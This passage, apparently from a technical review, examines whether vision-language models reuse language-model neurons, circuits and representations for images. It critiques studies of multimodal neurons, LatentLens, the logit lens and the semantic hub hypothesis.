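$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = \sum_i A^k_i \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m_i}$$

Training on an input doesn't update the neuron's output vector if the neuron is inactive, so text training could turn the vector towards "horses" and "ponies" only through passages that activated the neuron. This is an inference, and it doesn't establish which passages those were or whether image patches showing horses activate the neuron for a similar reason.

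### Do the words fit the picture?

Schwettmann and colleagues took the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each image and kept those that decode to readable words. A neuron qualified if at least seven of its top ten decodings were English dictionary words of three letters or more. Half of the neurons qualified, and the rest decode to fragments such as "lihood" but may still be important. One unreadable neuron, unit 15864 in layer 9, is among the top twenty entries for five of the seven photographs in the main table of examples.

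They then checked the readable neurons against 1,000 images using CLIPScore, which rates how well a text fits a picture. The best-scoring neuron for each image averaged 23.43. Shuffling the neurons among the images lowered that average to 21.74, while GPT-J's captions scored 23.62. The neurons' words therefore seem to fit almost as well as the captions, but the comparison favors the neurons because it matches the best of many word lists against one caption. The captions are also a weak standard, since nouns from human descriptions of the images score 27.89.

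The parts of the image where the neurons are active provide better evidence. Schwettmann and colleagues stretched each neuron's 14 × 14 grid of activations over the image and marked the most active 5%. They scored how well this region matched the object by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. In all 12 object categories they tried, the marked regions scored higher than those of random neurons from the same layers. In one example, unit 2019 scored 0.36, and the average map of all the top neurons scored 0.68.

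These neurons might still respond to any prominent object. To test this, the researchers took ten kinds of image and, for each kind, picked the 20 readable neurons that most often scored high. They then measured these neurons' activations on new images. The neurons were most active on the kind of image they had been picked for.

Single neurons can still be broad. The top neurons for one photograph decode to kittens, birds, aircraft, boats, mosquitoes and whales. For another photograph, most of the top neurons decode to words about cars and traffic, but one decodes to "herd", "racing" and "horses". The right noun seems to come from the combined contributions of many loosely relevant neurons.

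### What happens without them

When Schwettmann and colleagues ablated the 6,400 top-scoring neurons for an image, about 1.4% of the model's MLP neurons, the probability of the caption's noun fell by 80% on average. Ablating 6,400 random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it. Still, 6,400 is a very large number of neurons for one noun.

Captions often change much sooner. "A man surfing on a wave" becomes "a man in a kayak on a lake" after 50 neurons are ablated. "A man and his horse" is unchanged after 50 but becomes "the soldiers on the road" after 100. "A dog with a cat" ends up as "a tiger" after 3,200. Ablating 6,400 random neurons instead changes none of the three captions.

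The experiment confirms that the top neurons affect the caption, but it doesn't show that they are specific to the caption's subject. The researchers chose the neurons for their estimated effect on one noun in an image's caption, then measured their effect on that same noun. A harder baseline than random neurons would be the top neurons for a different image.

### The missing test on text

Schwettmann and colleagues tested these neurons only on images, so they don't show whether unit 2019 responds to horses in text. A simple test would be to run GPT-J on sentences about horses and sentences about other things, and compare the neuron's activation. One could then ablate the neuron and see whether "horse" becomes less likely at the end of "The cowboy climbed onto his".

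If the neuron passed both tests, it would be a clear case of reuse. The argument from how output vectors are learned makes reuse more likely, but the evidence covers only one VLM and does not include the text half of the test.

### Changing a cat into a clock

In *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023) searched LLaVA and InstructBLIP for neurons that turn image input into words. Their version of LLaVA was built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and InstructBLIP on Vicuna-7B. LLaVA's language model is updated in the second stage of training, while InstructBLIP's stays frozen.

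Their score needs no gradient. Just before the model writes a word $t$, they take each neuron's activation at the last position and multiply it by the amount its output vector favours that word:

$$s_{k,t} = A^k \,(W_U w_k)_t$$

$W_U$ is the output matrix. The final residual stream is the sum of everything the layers have added, so each neuron's direct contribution to the logit is one term in a sum. The score leaves out a neuron's effects through later layers, so it tends to pick neurons in late layers that directly raise the word's logit, whereas Schwettmann and colleagues' score can pick earlier ones that act on the image patches.

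The neurons seem to decode to words that closely fit the image. For an image of a snow-covered church, the top neuron in LLaVA decodes to "church", "Church", "churches", "Kirche" and "Kirchen". Averaged over 1,000 images, Pan and colleagues' neurons score 0.79 in LLaVA and 0.73 in InstructBLIP on how closely the decoded words match the noun. The neurons that Schwettmann and colleagues' method selects score 0.65 and 0.34.

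But most of this tidiness comes from how the neurons were selected. A neuron scores high for "church" partly because its output vector favours "church", so it will decode to "church". Their measure of specificity, which averages 2.33 for related words and 0.014 for random ones in LLaVA, has the same problem, because the related words are the ones that the neuron's output vector favours most.

The German words are more informative. LLaVA's image training uses English captions and conversations, so the neuron's association with "Kirche" probably came from multilingual text. InstructBLIP uses a different language model, and its top neuron for the same photograph also decodes to "church" and "Kirche". This is only one example, and without a comparison with the base model it can't show whether LLaVA's training altered the neuron.

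Pan and colleagues also compared the top 100 neurons for five different images containing the same thing. All five images shared more than 20% of these neurons in LLaVA, and mostly more than 40% in InstructBLIP. With the gradient method, the overlap was mostly below 10% in LLaVA and 30% in InstructBLIP. One would expect neurons that produce the word "church" to be active whenever the model is about to write it, perhaps even without a picture.

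They then edited these neurons. For each of the top five neurons for a noun, they looked for a small change $\Delta w$ to the output vector that makes the neuron favour a new word $t_1$ over the old word $t_0$, by minimising

$$A^k\big[(w_k+\Delta w)\cdot v_0 - (w_k+\Delta w)\cdot v_1\big] + \beta\,\lVert \Delta w \rVert$$

where $v_0$ and $v_1$ are the two words' columns in the output matrix and the last term keeps the change small. InstructBLIP originally captioned one photograph "a white cat sleeping in a tree". After editing, it produced "a white monkey sleeping in a tree", and with another target, "a white clock sleeping in a tree".

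The sleeping clock suggests that the edit changed the word but kept most of the model's information about the animal. In LLaVA, an edit from "bird" to "cat" also affected the caption of a second bird photograph, but didn't change a caption of a river. These examples are hand-picked, and Pan and colleagues don't give a success rate for them.

Such an edit could test whether the model uses the same neurons for text. If it does, the edited InstructBLIP should also write "clock" when the answer to a text-only question is "cat". Pan and colleagues tried their edits on images.

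### Three methods, three sets of neurons

Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, compared both methods with their own in MiniGPT-4, a VLM built on Llama-2-7B. Their method first erases an object from a photograph, fills in the background and keeps the neurons whose activation at the image tokens drops sharply. It then uses a gradient score like the one above to filter out neurons that don't help the model name the object.

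Sato and Takagi tested the methods on 90 images covering 30 kinds of object. They took the same number of neurons from each method and added random noise to those neurons' activations at the image tokens. Suppression is the share of captions that no longer name the target object. Retention is the share of captions for *other* objects that still name those objects correctly.

| Method | Where its neurons lie in MiniGPT-4 | Suppression | Retention |
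|---|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | Mostly earlier layers | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Pan and colleagues | Mostly the final layer | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Sato and Takagi | Middle to later layers | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The low retention in the first row is relevant to the GPT-J experiment because it suggests that the neurons the gradient score selects for one object also matter for many others, at least in this model. However, the noise was very large, with a scale of 40 to 120, while a change in activation of about 1 or 2 was typically enough to select a neuron. Adding this noise to the gradient method's neurons for "bear" produced a caption that repeated the letter R, while adding it to the neurons Sato and Takagi's method selected produced one that described the bear as a "large, dark-haired man standing on a rocky outcropping".

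The comparison is unfair to Pan and colleagues because their score is meant to be computed at the last position, but Sato and Takagi computed it at the image tokens and added the noise there too. A final-layer neuron at an image token can't influence the caption, because no attention layer remains to carry its output to the position where the model writes. Most of the neurons in that row therefore could not have suppressed anything.

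The three methods can find neurons in such different places without contradicting each other, because a picture of a bear has to pass through a whole chain of components before the model writes "bear", and each method's score favours a different part of that chain. Which neurons count as a model's "multimodal neurons" therefore depends partly on the method, so a claim that they existed before image training needs checking separately for each set.

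### Do language models and VLMs reason with the same units?

All of these neurons help to name things in pictures. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied multi-step reasoning instead and compared VLMs with separate text models. Their "neurons" are single rows or columns of weight matrices in both the attention layers and the MLPs, so "units" is a safer word.

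The text models solved written school mathematics problems and the VLMs solved geometry problems with diagrams. Cui and colleagues fed each model the problem together with its own worked solution. They counted a unit as active if zeroing it changed the output by at least a threshold $\sigma$ on every input $x$:

$$\lVert f(x) - f_{\text{without unit}}(x)\rVert_2 \ge \sigma$$

In practice they measured the change at the output of the unit's own layer, which takes much less compute than running the rest of the model. They then counted how many active units had the same position in both models.

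| VLM | Text model | Shared units | Share of all units active in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4,703 | 74.5% |
| Idefics3-8B | DeepSeek-LLaMA3-8B | 5,069 | 71.5% |
| InternVL2.5-4B | Qwen2.5-GRPO-3B | 2,967 | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-GRPO-3B | 2,645 | 68.3% |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | DeepSeek-LLaMA3-8B | 5,146 | 48.0% |

The overlap exceeds half in four of the five pairs. Most of the shared units are in the key matrices, which help determine how much attention a position receives.

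Cui and colleagues don't report how much overlap to expect by chance, but we can estimate it roughly for the first pair. Qwen2.5-7B has 512 key units in each of its 28 layers, or 14,336 in total. If each model's active units were chosen at random from these, the two models would share about 2,100, or 24% of the units active in either model. The actual overlap is far higher, so chance is not a good explanation.

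A more serious alternative is that many of these units are active on every input. Some may keep attention stable whatever the model is processing, which would put them in both lists. Ruling this out would require measuring the overlap on inputs that involve no reasoning, such as recipes.

None of the text models is the base of the VLM it is compared with. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, is a relative of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had its own training on mathematics. The high overlap fits the idea that both kept much of what they inherited from a common ancestor, but a direct comparison with that ancestor would be better evidence.

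### Why shared activity is weaker than shared function

The activity test measures the size of a unit's effect but not its direction, so a unit that pushed the output one way in the text model and the opposite way in the VLM would still count as shared. Its weights, and those of the components that receive its output, may have changed.

The test also covers every position in the input, including the question and the written solution, so a unit in the VLM can qualify by affecting how the model handles written mathematics, even if it does nothing with the diagram. Some of the overlap may exist only because both models were processing text.

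Cui and colleagues tested causation by zeroing all the shared units in three VLMs, and the score on every benchmark dropped to 0.0. Zeroing equally many random units from the same layers and matrices lowered scores much less. For example, it reduced one of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with images, from 48.8 to 36.4.

They conclude that the shared units are both necessary for reasoning and specific to it. The first claim is fair, but the zero scores count against the second. The benchmarks include POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, and ScienceQA, which is multiple choice. A model that had lost only its ability to reason would still recognize objects and could guess some answers correctly. Scoring zero on every benchmark suggests that the model stopped producing usable answers.

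In another test, the researchers amplified single units from the shared set and recorded which words became frequent. GPT-4o classified 96.3% of the units in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 80.4% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B as related to mathematics. But the prompts were mathematics problems, so mathematical words would be common in the output whichever unit they amplified. The percentages mean little without the same count for units outside the shared set.

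The nearest thing to evidence of shared function is their transfer method. They subtract the VLM's weights from the text model's, simplify the difference to a low-rank matrix $\Delta^{(r)}$, keep only the entries that belong to shared units (the mask $M$), and add a fraction $\beta$ of the result to the VLM:

$$\widetilde{W} = W_{\text{VLM}} + \beta\, M\big(\Delta^{(r)}\big)$$

This raised one MathVista score by an average of 2.0 points across five VLMs and changed POPE scores by at most about a point. On ScienceQA, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained 22.6 points and Idefics3 gained 14.6, while the other three changed by less than one. Weights from one model would be unlikely to help the other if the shared units did unrelated jobs in the two models.

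However, merging two models with a common ancestor can work without any special choice of units. Cui and colleagues also tried other merging methods on the shared units. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a plain linear merge scored 44.1 on the same MathVista measure, compared with 42.1 for their own method. They don't report the same merge on an equal number of units outside the shared set. If that merge helped just as much, the gains wouldn't be evidence that the shared units are special.

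## Do image tokens look like text inside the model?

A neuron can play the same role for images as for text only if it receives similar input in both cases. Another way to look for reuse is therefore to examine the vectors that reach the neurons. If the token for a patch on the horse's neck closely resembled the vector that GPT-J computes for the word "horse", reuse would be easy to explain. If the token resembled no text at all, it would be much more surprising that frozen models can caption images.

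To find out, researchers take the vector $h$ at an image token's position, in whichever layer interests them, and compare it with reference vectors $r_j$ that have known labels. The labels of the best matches serve as a reading of the token. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(h, r_j) = \frac{h \cdot r_j}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert r_j \rVert}$$

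which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. The choice of references gives three methods:

- Nearest input embedding: the references are the word vectors in the model's lookup table, before any layer has processed them.
- Logit lens: the references come from the output matrix, and the score is the plain dot product $h \cdot r_j$.
- Nearest contextual representation: the references are vectors that the language model itself computes, layer by layer, for words in real sentences. This is LatentLens, the method that Krojer and colleagues introduced. The vector for "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower also carries information about the tower.

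Krojer and colleagues give readings of 20 patches that they sampled at random. Here are two of them:

| Method | A patch at the input (Llama-3 with CLIP) | A patch at layer 16 (OLMo with CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest input embedding | "planted", "opies", "avou" | "him", "men", "Boys" |
| Logit lens | "uzey", "t'ôi", an unprintable token | "minority", "mostly", "oya" |
| LatentLens | "a vase sitting on a square table", "water glass on a white tablecloth", "cup and saucer on a wooden table" | "man with balding head standing near cart", "older man sitting on wooden bench", a phrase about diners |

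For the first patch, only LatentLens returns anything coherent. For the second, the input embeddings also point to men, while the logit lens returns nothing useful.

### LiMBeR's tokens match no better than random vectors

The earliest of these comparisons suggested that image tokens don't look like text when they enter the model. Schwettmann and colleagues found the five GPT-J input embeddings nearest to each of LiMBeR's projected vectors. For one patch of a snowboarder photograph, the nearest tokens were "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets". For another, they were "heels", "merits", "flames", "platform" and "fledged". The lists for random vectors looked much the same.

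Over 1,000 images, the words from the image tokens had an average CLIPScore of 19.17, and the words from random vectors had 19.22. Because an average could hide a minority of good matches, the researchers also compared the two full distributions of scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap, D, between their cumulative curves. D was 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p above 0.5). When the researchers compared the image tokens with nouns from human descriptions, D was above 0.9.

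Schwettmann and colleagues compared image tokens with isolated words that no layer had processed yet. They concluded that the projection doesn't translate images into related language, and that the translation happens deeper inside the transformer. The first conclusion is too broad, because an image token could fail this test and still resemble the vector the model computes for "snowboarder" in the middle of a sentence.

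### Words appear in LLaVA's later layers

The logit lens seemed to support the idea of late translation. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied it to LLaVA-1.5 on 170 photographs with large objects. In each photograph's best layer, the top word was the object's name on 23.7% of the patches that showed the object. The best layer averaged 25.7 of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was only 6.5%, again in a late layer.

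These percentages are hard to interpret as a measure of readability. They leave out correct readings that are more specific than the object's name, such as a piece of the word "diamond" on the pattern of a sweater. But picking the best layer separately for each photograph raises them. A useful comparison would be how often the same word appears on patches that don't show the object.

Neo and colleagues also tested where LLaVA stores information about an object. Before the language model processed the image tokens, they replaced selected ones with an average token computed from 50,000 other images. They asked LLaVA to describe the image, say whether the object was present, or answer an open question such as "What is on the bed?" The table gives the share of correct identifications that became wrong.

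| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches showing the object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The same patches and their immediate neighbours | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Patches with the highest gradient-based scores | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random patches | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The information is concentrated around the object's position, with some in neighbouring patches. Image encoders also store information about the whole picture in a few background tokens with unusually long vectors. Neo and colleagues found that replacing those tokens made almost no difference, so the language model doesn't seem to rely on them.

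The sample behind the first two columns seems small. The researchers kept 4,318 photographs after filtering, but the percentages match fractions with a denominator of about 40 (33.33% is 13/39, and 71.79% is 28/39). A second model, LLaVA-Phi, showed the same pattern on what appears to be a few hundred images, so the finding probably holds.

LLaVA thus depends on these tokens at the input, where the logit lens recovers hardly any of the right words. A token can be useful well before the layers where the logit lens can decode it.

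### LatentLens finds readable tokens from the first layer

Krojer and colleagues suspected that image tokens seemed unreadable because researchers had been comparing them with the wrong kind of text. They ran 2.99 million short captions of image regions through each language model and stored the word vectors from eight layers, keeping at most 20 examples of each word per layer. They then searched this collection for each image token's nearest neighbours.

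They tested 15 models: the nine frozen combinations whose captions they had scored, and six finished VLMs. For each model and layer, GPT-5 examined 100 patches, each marked on its image and shown with its five best-matching words. It counted a token as interpretable if at least one of the words named something in the patch, something related to it, or something elsewhere in the image.

| Method | Image tokens judged interpretable, averaged over all models and layers |
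|---|---|
| LatentLens | 68% |
| Nearest input embedding | 32% |
| Logit lens | 24% |

To check GPT-5's judgments, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves. They agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4% of them, which gives a kappa of 0.68 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). GPT-5 is therefore a decent judge but makes a fair number of mistakes.

In the nine frozen models, LatentLens mostly finds 60% to 85% of image tokens interpretable at every layer, including the input. The finished VLMs vary more. Molmo-7B-D reaches 86%, while LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B fall between 55% and 62%. Two larger models, LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, reach only 33% to 35%, and the researchers can't explain the drop.

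The older methods' results also vary widely with the language model. With OLMo, 34% to 62% of tokens have an interpretable nearest input embedding from the input onward, compared with less than 20% with Qwen2. So even the method that found nothing in LiMBeR finds many interpretable tokens in some other frozen models. But none of the 15 models uses GPT-J or BEIT, so we still don't know whether LatentLens could interpret LiMBeR's tokens.

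DINOv2, like BEIT, learned without text, yet its tokens are about as readable as CLIP's, so BEIT's lack of language training probably doesn't fully explain the LiMBeR result. The three-layer connector in these nine models doesn't explain it either. When Krojer and colleagues replaced that connector with a single matrix in the OLMo and CLIP model, the share of interpretable tokens changed by only 0.2 percentage points.

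### How good would a random match look?

Every vector has a nearest neighbour, and with millions of captions, some of those neighbours are bound to look sensible. The 68% figure means little until we know how high it would be by chance.

We can estimate how close a random match would be. With $N$ references spread evenly over a space of $d$ dimensions, the best cosine for a random vector is roughly

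$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}$$

The collection holds about 2.5 million vectors, and OLMo and Llama-3 use 4,096 dimensions, so if vectors pointed in random directions, the best match would have a cosine of about 0.08. At layer 16, the best matches for real image tokens in several models cluster around 0.15 to 0.2 and around 0.35 to 0.4, all above what chance would produce under that assumption. But 0.08 is too low an estimate of chance similarity, because language models don't spread their vectors evenly. Two unrelated vectors can be fairly similar because both contain some direction common to most of the model's activations.

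Krojer and colleagues retrained the connector between CLIP and OLMo and tested it during training, which provides a more useful baseline. LatentLens found 11.7% of tokens interpretable after 100 steps (800 examples) and 71.3% by the end of training. The caption collection was the same both times, so a large supply of visual phrases can't by itself produce the high score. Shrinking the collection to a thousandth of its size also supports this, since the average for three models fell from 71.6% to 58.4%, a smaller drop than one would expect if the matches were mostly due to chance.

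Another of their experiments suggests a higher baseline. They trained a connector only to answer whether an object was at the "top" or "bottom" of the picture. The share of interpretable tokens fell by 34.2 points, from 72.3% to about 38%, and the words that GPT-5 still accepted were the same few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". So a model can score about 38% on this test with words that give almost no information about the picture.

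A fair baseline for LatentLens is therefore between 12% and 38%, at least for this pair of models. The average of 68% is well above that range, but the finished VLMs that scored 33% to 35% are within it. A useful check for these models would be to show GPT-5 the words for one patch with an unrelated photograph and measure how often it still accepts them.

The gap between the methods may also be exaggerated. LatentLens draws its words from descriptions of images written by people, while the other methods draw from the model's entire vocabulary, which includes fragments of code such as "GetX". A vague match in LatentLens is therefore more likely to pass as a description. Restricting all three methods to words from the captions would make the comparison fairer.

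The "top" or "bottom" experiment also shows that training on captions makes image tokens more like words. They don't have to resemble words just because a language model receives them. Even with caption training, the words they resemble vary between training runs. Two connectors trained on captions with different random seeds shared, on average, only 2.5 of the five best words per token.

### How much of the translation happens before the first layer?

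LatentLens can match an image token with text from any layer, and the best match often comes from a different layer than the image token's own. In all six finished VLMs, image tokens at the input tend to match text from later layers, a pattern Krojer and colleagues call the Mid-Layer Leap. In OLMo with SigLIP, most image tokens at the input match words from layer 8. In Qwen2 with SigLIP, the best matches come from layer 16 whatever the depth of the image token.

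The word "bank" has the same input vector whether it means the side of a river or a building with a vault, and the model's first several layers use context to distinguish the two. An image token arrives after the encoder has already combined information from across the picture. It makes sense that such a token would resemble a word the model has already processed in context, and that a search through the lookup table of input vectors would miss the resemblance.

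This undermines the claim that translation happens only deep inside the model. In the models that Krojer and colleagues tested, the encoder and connector already produce something close to the language model's own representation of the content. The later layers then turn that content into the next word of a caption, and the logit lens mainly detects this later step. For one image containing printed text, LatentLens matches a token to "couch", while the logit lens returns "potato", the word likely to come next. When the logit lens finds words only in late layers, it may be detecting predictions, which form late for text as well.

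The neurons described by Schwettmann and colleagues fit this revised picture. A neuron that adds "horses" and "ponies" to the stream can still be essential for the caption if the incoming token already resembles a horse in context. The neuron would then be acting on familiar content, so reuse is more plausible than if it had to process an unfamiliar vector.

Krojer and colleagues also found that image tokens change direction very little as they pass through a frozen model. Their cosine with their own input vector often stays above 0.8 into the middle layers, while for text it often drops below 0.4 by layer 4. They take this as a sign that image tokens arrive already processed. But there is a simpler possible explanation. Image tokens are much longer vectors than text tokens, often by a factor of ten to a hundred. These models normalise the stream before each layer reads it, so a longer token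 doesn't get a proportionally larger update. If a layer adds a vector $\delta$ to a token $h$, then

$$\cos(h, h+\delta) \ge \sqrt{1 - \left(\lVert \delta \rVert / \lVert h \rVert\right)^2}$$

as long as $\delta$ is shorter than $h$. If it is a tenth as long, the cosine can't fall below 0.995. A very long token would keep its direction even if it were meaningless. The small change is therefore weak evidence that image tokens arrive processed. The match with middle-layer text at the input is better evidence, because length has no effect on that comparison.

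### Features learned from text fit image tokens only later

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict LatentLens. They trained a single matrix to connect a frozen CLIP encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it, a frozen 26-layer language model, then applied SAEs that other researchers had trained only on text. If image tokens consist of the same features as text, these SAEs should reconstruct them well.

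At each layer $\ell$, the researchers measured the average error over the $N$ image tokens,

$$E_\ell = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert v_i^{\ell} - \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(v_i^{\ell}) \right\rVert^2$$

where $v_i^\ell$ is the $i$-th image token at that layer. They also counted how many features were active, since text normally activates only a few. Finally, they took the three most strongly activated features for each image, leaving out those that are active on a large share of inputs, and asked GPT-4o whether the description of any of them matched the picture. For comparison, they ran the language model on text that contained the same visual information.

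All three measures converge around layer 18. Venhoff and colleagues infer that image tokens are misaligned with the language model's features before that layer, and that the early layers may be a poor place to insert an image.

Both results could be right. The SAE for layer 2 was trained only on text at layer 2. If an image token at layer 2 resembles text from layer 10, LatentLens can find the match, but that SAE will reconstruct the token poorly. The Mid-Layer Leap would therefore produce the kind of error in early layers that Venhoff and colleagues found. Applying the SAEs from middle layers to image tokens from early layers would test this explanation.

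Unlike the cosine, the error also depends on the vector's length. If a vector doubles in length and the SAE misses the same proportion of it, the error quadruples. Gemma's image tokens may be longer than its text tokens, as they are in the other frozen models, and that alone would raise the error. But length wouldn't explain why the feature descriptions also start to match only later, so it is probably not the only cause.

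Gemma's weights never changed, so the later-layer features whose descriptions match the picture must be directions the model already used for text. This is stronger evidence for reuse than a similar result in a tuned VLM would be. However, the match is only between the picture and a description of the feature, and the experiment didn't test whether removing a feature would change the answer.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

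Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that a language model's middle layers represent inputs with the same meaning in similar ways, whether the inputs are English, Chinese, code or pictures. The name comes from a theory that the human brain has a central region that combines information from different senses.

For an image $x$, its caption $c$ and an unrelated caption $u$, the hypothesis predicts that

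$$\cos(h_x, h_c) > \cos(h_x, h_u)$$

The unrelated caption serves as a baseline. If image and text vectors are similar merely because both come from the same model, the unrelated caption should be as close to the image as the matching one. Wu and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 photographs with LLaVA-7B, which adds images to a text model, and Chameleon-7B, which learned from text and images together from the start. In both models, matching captions were closer to the images than unrelated ones were.

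The models differ when the comparison moves from whole images to individual patches. Wu and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the probability a patch gives to the name of the object it shows with the probability it gives to the name of a random object. In LLaVA, the right name gets a clearly higher probability. In Chameleon, it gets a higher probability in only one middle layer, and the difference there isn't statistically significant.

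This result is surprising because Chameleon had much more opportunity to learn a shared representation. LLaVA's patches may be closer to words because its connector had to produce vectors that an existing text model could use, whereas Chameleon could develop its own way of representing patches and connect them to words elsewhere. But these are only two models, with many other differences, and LatentLens might find readable patches in Chameleon that the logit lens misses.

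Despite the poor readings, Wu and colleagues could control Chameleon's answers using word vectors. They asked it to name both colours in two-colour images. Starting at a chosen layer, they replaced the vectors for all patches of one colour with a vector built from the output matrix by subtracting the old colour word's vector from the new one's. An attempt succeeded only if Chameleon named the new colour and still named the unchanged colour correctly. With the best choice of starting layer, it did so in more than 80% of 48 cases.

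The second colour is a control that rules out the possibility that the inserted word just makes the model repeat one colour everywhere. The result shows that Chameleon's later layers can treat a word vector at an image position as information about the image. It doesn't show that Chameleon's own red patches contain anything like the vector for "red", and the weak patch readings give some reason to doubt that they do. Wu and colleagues didn't run this image intervention on LLaVA, whose patches do look like words.

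### Does the model use the part that looks like a word?

A readable image token may have no effect on the output. Neo and colleagues found background patches that the logit lens decodes as numbers, perhaps a count of the objects in the picture. When they ablated the tokens for those patches, LLaVA's description stayed the same. The numbers also remained readable at the same positions, so they can't have come from the patches, and the language model apparently added them.

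Readability also doesn't predict caption quality. LatentLens finds 77.4% of tokens interpretable in Llama-3 with DINOv2 and 62.3% in Llama-3 with SigLIP, but the DINOv2 version's captions score 4.5 out of 10, while the SigLIP version's score 7.0. An image token can resemble "animal in grass" closely enough for the judge to call it interpretable and still lack the detail a good caption needs.

Even a close match leaves most of the image token's vector unexplained. If the token has a cosine of 0.4 with its best text match, the part along the text vector's direction accounts for $0.4^2$, or 16%, of its squared length. At a cosine of 0.2, the share is 4%. Some of the rest may resemble other words, but it may also carry information that has no counterpart in text, and the model could be relying on that information.

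For the same reason, the model may process similar vectors with different components. The horse neuron might respond to the part of an image token that resembles the word "horse", or to a visual part that no sentence produces. The logit lens and LatentLens would return the same words in both cases. Nikankin and colleagues found little overlap between image and text circuits, which is a reason not to assume that tokens with similar meanings use the same components.

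Interventions can settle some of this, and a few of the existing ones help:

- Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the object's tokens and their neighbours to the last position, where LLaVA writes its answer. Blocking it in layers 1 to 10 had no effect, while blocking it in layers 15 to 24 cut performance to 82% of normal and blocking it everywhere cut it to 67%. LLaVA therefore draws on these tokens directly, mostly after the early layers, but the experiment removes the readable and unreadable parts together. The remaining 67% suggests that other routes exist.
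- *Multi-modal Auto-regressive Modeling via Visual Words (2024)* reports that a VLM performed nearly as well when its image features were replaced by combinations of word embeddings. This comes closer to testing whether the text-like part is enough. But that model had been trained with a method designed to express images through words, so an ordinary VLM might do much worse. With unrestricted weights, tens of thousands of word embeddings can also be combined to imitate almost any vector.

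The missing experiment would split each image token in a frozen model into the part that lies along its best text matches and the remainder, then run the model on each part separately. If the text-like part were enough for a good caption but the remainder weren't, that would show that the resemblance matters. Researchers would also need to rescale the parts, because image tokens are such long vectors, and try the same split with text matches from an unrelated image.

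That would still not show whether the same components process both. The researchers could record which neurons and attention heads are activated by the text-like part and which by the matching sentence, then ablate the ones they share. If this worsened both the caption and the model's answer to a written question about horses, the components that already processed text would be processing the picture in the same way.

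## Does the same task use the same circuit when it is posed as a picture and as text?

A VLM might use the same components to count the bananas in a picture as it does to count how many times "banana" occurs in a list of words. Nikankin and colleagues tested for this kind of overlap on five tasks in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Each task has a text version and a picture version, with nearly the same question. The table gives accuracy in percent, text first and picture second.

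| Task | Text version | Picture version | Qwen2-VL | Pixtral | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | A list of seven objects | A generated picture of objects | 79.3 / 70.9 | 49.3 / 66.1 | 89.3 / 73.4 |
| Arithmetic | A calculation with two two-digit numbers | A calculation in black type on white | 99.2 / 67.6 | 25.7 / 22.7 | 99.0 / 87.5 |
| Spatial ordering | A sentence listing the colours of four objects | A rendered scene of four objects | 86.8 / 74.2 | 77.4 / 80.6 | 76.1 / 46.0 |
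| Factual recall | The name of a person or landmark | A photograph | 73.5 / 68.1 | 83.4 / 45.0 | 80.7 / 66.5 |
| Sentiment | A short description of a scene | A generated picture of a scene | 97.4 / 92.6 | 98.3 / 69.7 | 98.7 / 92.6 |

The models do better with text in 13 of the 15 pairs, all except Pixtral's counting and ordering. Nikankin and colleagues set out to explain this gap. Pixtral gets most of the arithmetic wrong in both versions, so its arithmetic circuits are for a task it can barely do.

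### Finding a circuit for each version

In place of patching each component, Nikankin and colleagues use a gradient estimate, attribution patching with integrated gradients. Take one picture with three bananas and another with two. The score of component $u$ is

$$E(u) = \left| (a'_u - a_u) \cdot \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \left. \frac{\partial LD}{\partial a_u} \right|_{e' + \frac{i}{5}(e - e')} \right|$$

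Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the component's activations on the first and second pictures, $LD$ is the logit difference between "three" and "two", and $e$ and $e'$ are the input embeddings of the two prompts. At $i = 1$ the model runs on a blend that is mostly the second prompt, and at $i = 5$ it runs on the first prompt.

Plain attribution patching takes the gradient at a single point, which can give a misleading estimate. If an attention head already gives almost all its attention to one token, a small change hardly affects the output, even if replacing the head's whole activation would change the answer. Averaging over five blends makes the estimate less likely to miss such a head. Because the score is an absolute value, a component that pushes towards the wrong answer can also score high and enter the circuit.

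Nikankin and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions as two components. They averaged the scores over three-quarters of the prompts, then used the remaining quarter to find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. The circuits range from 1% of all components, for written arithmetic in Qwen2-VL, to 20% in several cases. They report average sizes of 7% for text and 15% for pictures, but the sizes they list for individual tasks average about 5% and 13%.

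### What an overlap of 18% means

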